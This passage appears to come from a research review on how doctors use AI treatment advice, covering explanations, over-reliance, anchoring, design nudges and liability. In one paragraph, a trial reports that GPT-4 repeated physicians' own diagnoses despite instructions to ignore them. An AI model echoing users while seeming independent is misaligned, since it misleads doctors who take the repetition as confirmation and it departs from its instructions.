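Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had already found a pattern similar to Xu's in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Their 1,626 online participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. In studies before this one, the AI had been much more accurate than the people using it, so people could improve just by trusting it more. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good.

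On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. When they also saw highlights of the words that had influenced the AI, they reached 88%. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot. Replacing the AI's highlights with phrases a researcher had picked by hand did not significantly improve accuracy, which suggests that poor explanations were not the main problem. People seem to take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is correct.

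A model explanation also describes the model, but the doctor wants to know about the patient. Hildt discusses a study in which three neural networks diagnosed stages of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. All three were more than 82% accurate, but the method used to explain their predictions highlighted partly different brain regions for each. A doctor could easily mistake one network's highlighted regions for a finding about the disease.

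Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer. But even an accurate explanation would not solve the sepsis doctor's problem. If the software recommends a litre of fluid because the patient's blood pressure is low, that is a sensible reason even when her heart is failing and the fluid would harm her.

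Finally, checking an explanation takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh this effort against what they expect to gain. Across five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted as many wrong answers with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, because checking the AI's route was much less work than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers made the explanations easier to follow or paid more for right answers.

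The earlier example of the sepsis doctor shows why she might sensibly ignore an explanation. Working out the dose herself was worth 3 points on average, after subtracting 1 point for the effort, and accepting a wrong dose was worth −4. An explanation that exposes an error therefore gains her 7 points. Her model was wrong a quarter of the time, so checking the explanation each time is worth

0.25 × d × 7 − c = 1.75d − c

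where d is the share of errors that the explanation exposes and c is the effort of checking it. If it exposes every error, she should check it as long as that costs her less than 1.75 points. If it exposes one error in ten, checking is worthwhile only below 0.175 points, or about a sixth of the effort of working out the dose. The calculation assumes that she is as accurate as usual when the model is wrong and never rejects good advice by mistake. Higher stakes for the patient would justify more checking, but no amount of diligence helps if the explanation exposes nothing.

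### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this well, because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A passage from a trusted source that states the fact in question also does this well. A list of the inputs that most influenced the answer usually doesn't let a person verify it.

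Fok and Weld examined 29 comparisons from earlier research, including one on sepsis treatment. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and people with AI outperformed both in only three. In those three, people also outperformed both when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known, and the five successes involved mazes and questions with definite answers.

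The theory may also explain why dermatologists sometimes benefit from explanations. The AI in the 2023 melanoma study marked features that dermatologists already look for in a mole, so they could check whether each feature was there. A recommended dose for sepsis is harder to check because nobody knows for certain how the patient will respond. The doctor can still check parts of the reasoning, such as whether the software used the patient's correct weight or an old test result.

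Fok and Weld also describe a maze with three exits, in which the task is to find the nearest one. The AI recommends an exit and draws the route to it. The person can now see that the route is valid, but not whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld did not test this example, but they predict that this explanation would not help much, whereas drawing the shortest route to each exit would.

A good reason for surgery does not show that surgery is better than radiotherapy, just as a route to one exit does not show that the other exits are further away. A contextual explanation would set out all the routes, but the man with prostate cancer has no single nearest exit, because the best treatment depends on what he cares about. He can check whether the software's goal matches his own only if someone tells him what that goal is.

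### Evidence beside the answer

If people need something to check, developers could show them the evidence itself. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues studied this in *Show me the evidence* (2026) with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its level of certainty, and it was wrong about half of them. People then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

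All participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents it had used. One group also read a written justification of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group read neither.

| | Justification of verdict | Explanation of certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
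| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. But people who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents. Some seem to have treated the explanation as a summary and read no further. That did no measurable harm in this study, but a doctor who reads a summary of a trial and skips the trial report will miss any errors in the summary.

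People said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. In the windmill case, a reader could open a document and find the original quotation, according to which a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. Checking a document this way is much more like tracing a route through a maze than reading about the AI's reasoning is.

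The experiment cannot show that evidence reduces over-reliance, though, because Warren and colleagues gave everyone access to it and had no comparison group that saw the AI's verdict without documents. Evidence can also mislead people. Some participants trusted documents more because they contained statistics, without knowing who had produced them, and the doctors in Chanda's study were much more likely to give up a right answer when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one.

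### The missing comparison

There is almost no direct evidence that contextual explanations restore informed choice. Nagendran and colleagues included an estimate of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, but they showed it alongside three other explanations, so its effect can't be isolated. The knee replacement trial by Jayakumar and colleagues comes closer, since people who used its decision aid felt better informed. But it did not compare the aid with a recommendation alone, so it does not show whether such information would protect people from an AI's advice.

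Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of highlighting the best evidence for both possible answers. In one version, people saw both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. They then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Information about alternatives can evidently make people doubt a recommendation without helping them find a better answer. That is a concern for the sepsis doctor, who may have no time to resolve the doubt.

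For the man with prostate cancer, an explanation should also relate the options to his values, and there is some evidence that people want this. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a choice of three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with their children. People most often chose an adviser that gave reasons based on the values they had ranked higher but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They chose it 40% of the time, about ten percentage points more than an adviser that recommended the favoured option for reasons based on the competing value.

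The study measured which adviser people preferred and did not test whether they decided better. It also shows that an appeal to a person's values can support opposite choices. One adviser could defend the promotion to a devoted parent by saying the extra money would support the family. Similarly, software could tell a man who loves his wife that surgery will give them more years together, or that surveillance will protect their sex life. Either reason could steer him if it is the only one he reads.

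No experiment seems to have compared the same recommendation given alone, with a model explanation, and with a contextual explanation, and measured whether people made an informed choice. Such an experiment should also include a group that receives the contextual information without a recommendation. The two explanations should be equally long, in case people are impressed by longer text.

For the prostate decision, researchers could also randomly vary which treatment the software recommends. Suppose 70% of men choose surgery when the software recommends it and 30% when it recommends surveillance. The recommendation then shifts the share choosing surgery by 40 percentage points, regardless of what the men care about. If that gap stayed at 40 points with a model explanation but shrank to 10 with a contextual one, the contextual explanation would have reduced the software's influence. The researchers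 would still have to check that the men could name the alternatives and that their choices matched priorities they had stated beforehand, since a man can ignore the advice without making an informed choice. Giving real patients random recommendations would be unethical, so the first trials would have to ask men to imagine the diagnosis.

For sepsis, the researchers could include both plausible and extreme errors in the recommended doses, then measure how often doctors reject the bad doses and accept the good ones. Each version of the explanation would have to match the dose shown with it, which the eye-tracking study did not attempt.

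## Which ways of presenting advice leave the judgement with the person?

Besides explaining a recommendation, designers can replace it with evidence or a warning, hold it back until the doctor has made up her own mind, or make it harder to accept without thinking. Researchers have tested all of these ideas, though seldom on treatment decisions. The results of the one detailed comparison with sepsis doctors went against expectations from earlier research.

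### Evidence instead of an answer

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two imaginary friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. She does the same for any alternative you raise, but never tells you what to do. Miller argues that decision-support software works like Bluster and should work more like Prudence. When he asked the audience at a talk which friend they preferred, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster, but this is weak evidence of how well doctors would decide with either kind of advice.

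Miller calls his proposal evaluative AI. The software may cut a long list down to the plausible options, but it does not pick one. The person chooses an option to examine, and the software shows the evidence for and against it. In Miller's example, a program for skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back fit that diagnosis, but its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour do not. She can then examine the other two diagnoses in the same way.

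The design follows research showing that experts tend to pick out a few likely answers by intuition and then look for evidence that would confirm or rule out each one. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Ordinary software makes this harder because it supplies both the conclusion and the case for it, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend".

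Evaluative AI requires more effort from its users. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and he recommends the approach only for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore. The approach therefore suits the man with prostate cancer much better than the sepsis doctor. But Miller also says evaluative AI does not help people work out what they value, which the man would still have to do.

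The first tests of the idea gave conflicting results. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each. The error score squares the gap between the estimate and the truth, so someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| What people saw | Error score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
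|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error could be due to chance, but people who had evidence available were significantly slower. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence for every stranger.

This was not a very fair test of Miller's idea. The "evidence" was a model explanation sorted into two columns, listing the facts that had pushed the model's own estimate up or down. The participants were not experts, and the model was hardly better at the task than they were. Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues on house prices, in which people who saw evidence for several answers and no recommendation made better decisions and took no longer. Le's participants saw some of the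 evidence without asking for it, which may have helped.

### A flag or an instruction

A simpler change is to reword the advice so that it describes the situation instead of naming an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

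Some participants had no AI advice. Others saw advice from a fair model or from one the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either prescriptive, recommending an action such as calling for police help, or descriptive, only flagging a call "for risk of violence". The descriptive form showed no flag when the model would have suggested medical help.

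Without AI, clinicians were no more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. When the biased model gave prescriptive advice, their odds of calling the police were 54% higher for an African-American man than for a white man, and 49% higher for a Muslim man than for one whose religion the summary did not mention. When the same model gave flags instead, neither difference was significant.

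The next table shows how strongly each kind of advice affected people's decisions to call the police. The odds ratios compare cases where the model suggested violence or police help with cases where it did not.

| | Prescriptive, fair model | Prescriptive, biased model | Flag, fair model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
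| Other participants | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

Given the instructions, "this man may be violent" and "call the police" meant nearly the same thing, yet the wording had a strikingly large effect. A person who sees a flag still has to decide whether the man really is dangerous, and Adam and colleagues think this gave clinicians a chance to correct the model's mistakes.

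Flags may also have made it easier for clinicians to ignore good advice. Clinicians seem to have followed the fair model's flags less than its prescriptive advice, though the intervals overlap. A hospital that uses flags could therefore lose some of the benefit of an accurate model, much as Copenhagen's emergency dispatchers gained little from their alerts.

*Owning Decisions* argues that descriptive systems leave a person to make the value judgements about what to do, but that the information they provide can still favour some goals over others. If the urologist's screen flags a high risk of the cancer spreading but has no flag for erectile dysfunction, it favours surgery even though it doesn't recommend a treatment.

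### One treatment, several, or some to avoid

Sivaraman and colleagues compared three ways of presenting their sepsis model's advice. Between October and December 2025, 228 American critical care physicians each worked through four to six written cases, choosing among 14 to 16 treatment plans for the patient's next four hours. The researchers picked the kinds of complex case on which the model had performed poorly in old records. One patient was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53. She needed treatment quickly, but faint crackles in her lungs suggested that a lot of fluid might harm her.

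Five sepsis experts had rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the model's advice. A choice counted as optimal if no plan for that patient had a higher rating. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one format and left one case per physician without advice. They also estimated how often physicians would have chosen optimally by always following the advice.

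| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). In the analysis planned in advance, which used the full seven-point ratings, this advantage was only just significant (p = 0.049). No format differed significantly from having no advice, though the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). The main result therefore does not establish that the AI helped anyone, although an exploratory analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice did show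 a benefit.

The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is the more surprising result. The recommendations were mostly poor, but the physicians who saw them did not do badly. To find out why, the researchers arranged the plans on a grid, with fluid along one axis and vasopressors along the other. They called a plan adjacent if it matched the recommendation on one axis and was one step away on the other, such as the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor instead of none.

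When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of physicians who saw it chose an adjacent plan, compared with 25.5% of those who treated the same patients without advice. When it was good, 21.3% of those who saw it chose an adjacent plan, compared with 48.7% of those without advice. The contrast between good and poor advice was statistically significant, and when the advice was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. For the woman with the kidney infection, physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to make the vasopressor depend on how she responded to fluid, although the model cannot recommend conditional plans.

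Sivaraman and colleagues use the term "advice adaptation" for when a physician sees a recommendation she did not expect, looks at the patient again, and moves part of the way towards it. One participant spent more time thinking about the patient because it felt as if someone was watching. Only seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder or reassess the case, but five of them had seen a single recommendation.

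The result counts against the common view that less prescriptive advice is safer. That view is reasonable, because a list is more likely than a single answer to contain something right and the doctor still has to choose. But physicians who saw options to consider picked a listed plan 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without advice, and the size of this shift did not depend significantly on whether the list was good. When the AI wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The lists also annoyed physicians. One found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 said they would rather see what to do than what to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that a single recommendation took less effort to read and so left more attention for the patient.

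Advice adaptation is not a reliable safeguard. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, up from 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the treatment was a poor one. Adaptation also worked partly because, in these cases, a good plan often lay next to the model's bad recommendation. If the best plan had been in the other direction, physicians who moved towards the recommendation would have moved further from the best plan. Six cases are too few to show how often that happens, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting their data. In Festor's simulated ward, doctors moved their doses part of the way towards dangerous ones, which shows how the same habit can do harm.

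Differences between the two experiments may explain why Adam's result seems to contradict Sivaraman's. Adam's participants had only two choices, so they could not adapt the advice, and the flag for violence did not specify an action. Sivaraman's lists still consisted of treatments to give or avoid. Neither experiment tested presenting evidence for and against each option, so neither result refutes Miller's proposal. Sivaraman's result also depends on treatments that can be adjusted in steps. The man with prostate cancer cannot have slightly less surgery, so if the recommendation is poor, he has no similar option to choose instead.

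### Who decides first

People's judgements tend to shift towards the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The obvious remedy is to ask doctors for their own answer before showing them the software's.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI results to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results straight away. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's results.

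| | AI shown at once | Radiologist answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI flagged a finding | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The "clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. With so few participants, most of these differences are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. Answering first weakened the AI's influence whether the AI was right or wrong. It took no extra time, which surprised the researchers. The drawback was that the radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. They also found the AI less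 useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

If the AI is better than the doctor, weakening its influence can make her decisions worse. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's opinion before answering, while the other answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical websites, and then saw the AI's opinion. In both groups the AI could then compare the two opinions, listing where they agreed and disagreed and commenting on each diagnosis.

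Physicians scored 85% when the AI's advice came first and 82% when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores were significantly higher than the 75% the second group scored before seeing the advice. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher when the advice came first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who relied on it more would be expected to do well. Its advice contained no planted errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order helps physicians catch errors.

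Everett and colleagues also found a problem with asking the doctor first. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. The physicians had pasted their answers into the same conversation, and the AI apparently tended to echo them despite instructions to ignore them. Doctors could mistake this repetition for independent confirmation. The software should therefore work out its answer before it receives the doctor's, and hide it until the doctor has answered. Sivaraman's sepsis model partly avoids this problem because it works from the patient's record rather than a conversation, though the record includes treatments doctors have already chosen.

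The study of skin diagnoses by Xu and colleagues contrasts with Everett's. According to Columbia's biomedical informatics department, people who saw the AI's suggestion first were more likely to defer to it. Physicians did too, especially when the suggestion came with a written explanation. Xu had not expected such a clear effect in experienced clinicians. Both results could easily be true, because Everett measured how well physicians did with an AI that was usually right, while Xu examined how readily people followed one that was sometimes wrong.

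Asking for the doctor's answer first lets a hospital calculate over-reliance and the weight of advice, however good the model is. Both calculations require knowing what the doctor thought before seeing the model's advice.

### Making people slow down

Asking for a first answer is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of these functions with ordinary designs. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The forcing designs made people click a button to see the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then revise. The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and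 an explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence.

| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. On the complete answer, including the replacement, people followed the AI's errors about as often with the forcing designs as with the other kind. Overall accuracy did not improve. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a short delay may work about as well as asking for a first answer.

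Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the designs helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance, although both groups became better at picking the ingredient to remove. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs could widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't. Holstein and colleagues' bonus payments had a similar overall result.

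Miller objects that this is still Bluster's approach with a delay added. After the delay, people get one answer and the reasons for it, with no help on the alternatives. The experiment also took only about 15 minutes, and a doctor who has waited through the same delay for six months might spend it answering messages instead of thinking about the case.

### Warning lights

Software could tell people when to be careful instead of slowing them down at every decision. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a follow-up to their trial of flawed ChatGPT suggestions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

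The design combined a general reminder with a rating for each case. The reminder gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, three language models from different families rated the recommendation's accuracy, and physicians saw the average as a number and a red, amber or green light. The control group saw only the recommendations. Physicians with the reminder and the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

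That is a substantial improvement from something a hospital could add cheaply. But the score covers all six cases, so the physicians in the treatment group may have rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice, or both. They also received the reminder and the lights together, so the trial does not show how much each contributed.

The lights probably did more than prompt people to think, because they also gave a second opinion from three other models. A physician could do well just by following advice marked green and ignoring advice marked red. She would then be trusting the lights instead of ChatGPT, without using much more of her own judgement. This would still help patients as long as the lights were right. But the researchers had written the errors into the recommendations on purpose, and other models may spot such errors more easily than mistakes that all language models tend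 to make. A fairer test would include cases where the light is green and the advice is wrong.

A sensible design for the sepsis doctor would combine several of these features. She would enter her own dose first, then see one recommended plan, with a warning if the case is complex. She could open the other plans with a click, which Sivaraman and colleagues call progressive disclosure. The doctors in Festor's study entered their own doses first, but nobody has tested the whole combination.

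### The prostate consultation, screen by screen

Catching the software's errors is not enough for the man with prostate cancer. The same software could take him and the urologist through six screens instead of sending him straight to a surgeon.

| Screen | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At home, a week before | He answers questions about leakage, erections, repeated biopsies and living with an untreated cancer | Partly tested, in the knee replacement trial, as one part of a larger decision aid |
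| 2. The urologist alone | She sees his test results and answers, and records which treatments are suitable. The software shows no ranking | Tested for diagnosis, with mixed results, but not for treatment options |
| 3. Both together | Three treatments side by side, with outcomes per 100 men and what counts for and against each | A reasoned guess. Tests of evidence without a recommendation conflict, and none involved patients |
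| 4. Both together | He says which way he is leaning and why | A reasoned guess, based on the studies of who decides first |
| 5. If he asks for it | The software's ranking, its goal and how close the options are | Advice on request tested with members of the public choosing food. The rest is a guess |
| 6. Before booking | He names the treatments he is turning down and his reasons | A reasoned guess, based on the advice of Di Palma and colleagues |

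On the second screen, the urologist answers before the software does, but for a different reason from the sepsis doctor's. She decides only which options are medically reasonable, so that she will notice if the software removes one. She does not have to guess the best treatment for a man she has not yet spoken to.

The third screen should show its evidence without requiring a click, since more than a third of Kornowicz's evaluative AI group did not always open it. It should also give sources for all three treatments. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who had started with a wrong answer adopted the model's correct one 77% of the time when they thought a source supported it, and 34% when they did not. If only surgery had a link to a trial, he would probably find surgery more persuasive, even though the link would not make it a better treatment for him.

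By the fifth screen, he has already said what he prefers, so he can compare the ranking with his own view. It might read: "This ranking counts only progression of the cancer over 15 years. Surgery 10.5%, radiotherapy 11.0%, active monitoring 25.9%." He can see that it leaves out effects on his sex life, and that surgery is ahead of radiotherapy by one man in 200. The screen would also need a note that the monitoring in that trial was less thorough than surveillance is today. It should not mark the ranking with a green light, because that would suggest that surgery is the correct answer. A green light could show how reliable the software's predictions are, if it is clearly labelled as such.

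All this takes longer than a ten-minute appointment. For the first screen, the urologist only has to read the patient's answers, and because his decision is not urgent, the hospital could spread the other screens over two visits. Some men will find six screens tiring and ask the urologist what she would do. She can tell them, preferably after the fourth screen, when she knows what matters to them.

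Researchers could test the order of the screens without withholding anything from anyone. They could show half of the men the ranking before asking which way they were leaning, and the other half afterwards, then compare how many in each group chose the top-ranked treatment.

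## Are clinicians free to overrule the model, in practice and in law?

Doctors have the formal right to disagree with nearly every decision-support model. But a doctor can see that the software is wrong and follow it anyway because she fears a lawsuit or a reprimand. How free she is in practice depends on the consequences of disagreeing, and on whether she has the time and information to find a reason to disagree.

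### How jurors treat a doctor who overruled the AI

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied the legal risk with mock jurors in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one sued for missing a lung cancer. Some participants read that no AI was involved. Others read that an AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some of them were also told how often the AI was wrong. All participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

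| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Rejecting a correct AI finding raised the share of jurors who sided with the patient by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 points for the cancer, compared with having no AI. Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little protection when both missed the abnormality, as jurors treated the radiologist about the same as one who had missed it without AI.

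Disclosing the AI's error rate helped the radiologist, at least in the brain case. Some jurors learned that the AI is wrong 1% of the time when it reports no abnormality. That is a sensible reason for leniency, because it makes the bleed sound like one most people would have missed. Others learned that half of the AI's flags are false alarms. That is a weaker reason, because an even chance of a brain bleed is a good reason to look again. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people often think of AI as magic, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. In the cancer case, disclosure changed the result by only 6 or 7 points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size.

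Participants read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Both stories were about missed diagnoses, so participants never judged a radiologist who had accepted a false alarm and put a patient through needless treatment.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that did cover treatment, in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more leniently than doctors who rejected it. Doctors who rejected an unusual dose and gave the standard one received no similar leniency. Overruling the software therefore does little to protect a doctor from blame.

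A radiologist can also avoid blame by ordering more tests. Suppose she would reject 1,000 flags as false, but 50 of them are real. If all 50 patients sued and juries voted as the participants did in the brain case, she would lose about 36 cases, compared with 28 if no AI had been involved. Ordering a further scan for all 1,000 patients would prevent most of those lawsuits with little downside for her, but 950 of the scans would be unnecessary. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. *Radiologist burnout* adds that some institutions keep a permanent record of AI findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer could easily find a flag that the radiologist rejected.

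The urologist could face the same problem. Suppose the software recommends surgery, the man chooses surveillance because he wants to protect his sex life, and the cancer later spreads. A jury might see only that she let him turn down the "right" treatment. Her best defence would probably be a note recording the priorities he described and showing that he knew all three options. Neither experiment tested such a defence. If she doubts it would work, she may press him to have surgery, and her fear of being sued would then displace his choice.

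Bernstein's group has since found a way for radiologists to reduce the legal risk. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed while using AI. The radiologist had read the scan either once, with the AI's result, or twice, first without it and then with it. Almost 75% sided with the patient after a single reading and 53% after two, although the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. The study did not examine why, as Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out, but reading the scan twice may have looked like proof of independent judgement. Deciding before seeing the AI's result can weaken its influence, so a workflow that helps doctors think for themselves may also reduce their liability, though only if they have time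 to read every scan twice.

### Who should pay when the advice is wrong?

The American Medical Association (AMA), which insists that doctors stay in the loop, called in November 2026 for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Under the AMA's policy, AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harm caused by the product's errors.

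The AMA had explained its reasoning in an issue brief a few weeks earlier. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that nobody should expect physicians to keep AI from harming patients when so much of the technology's development and use is outside their control. One of the AMA's examples is software that bases a plausible treatment recommendation on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to check. If the sepsis software used an old blood test and never showed its date, it would be unfair to blame the doctor for missing the error.

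Developers also use contracts to pass responsibility to doctors. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving a tool for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses, which make one party to a contract cover the other's legal losses.

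A weakness of the proposed shield is that "as intended" could mean two things. If a doctor uses a tool as intended only when she follows it, the shield would protect her when she accepts a bad recommendation but not when she rejects a good one. That would make overruling the software even riskier than it is now. If the intended use includes checking the advice and sometimes rejecting it, the law would have to protect reasonable decisions to follow or reject it. A broad shield could also give doctors less reason to check the advice.

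Patients would still need someone to compensate them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes this easier by treating software as a product. A patient can claim against the manufacturer of a defective program without proving negligence. In the United States, Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts increasingly hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do. Public opinion may be slower to change. Johns Hopkins researchers, whom Bettelheim also cites, found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

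### Pressure from employers

Clinicians can face daily pressure from their employers even if they are never sued. The best-known allegations of pressure to follow a model concern nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need nursing-home care or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth used it for older Americans with privately run Medicare plans.

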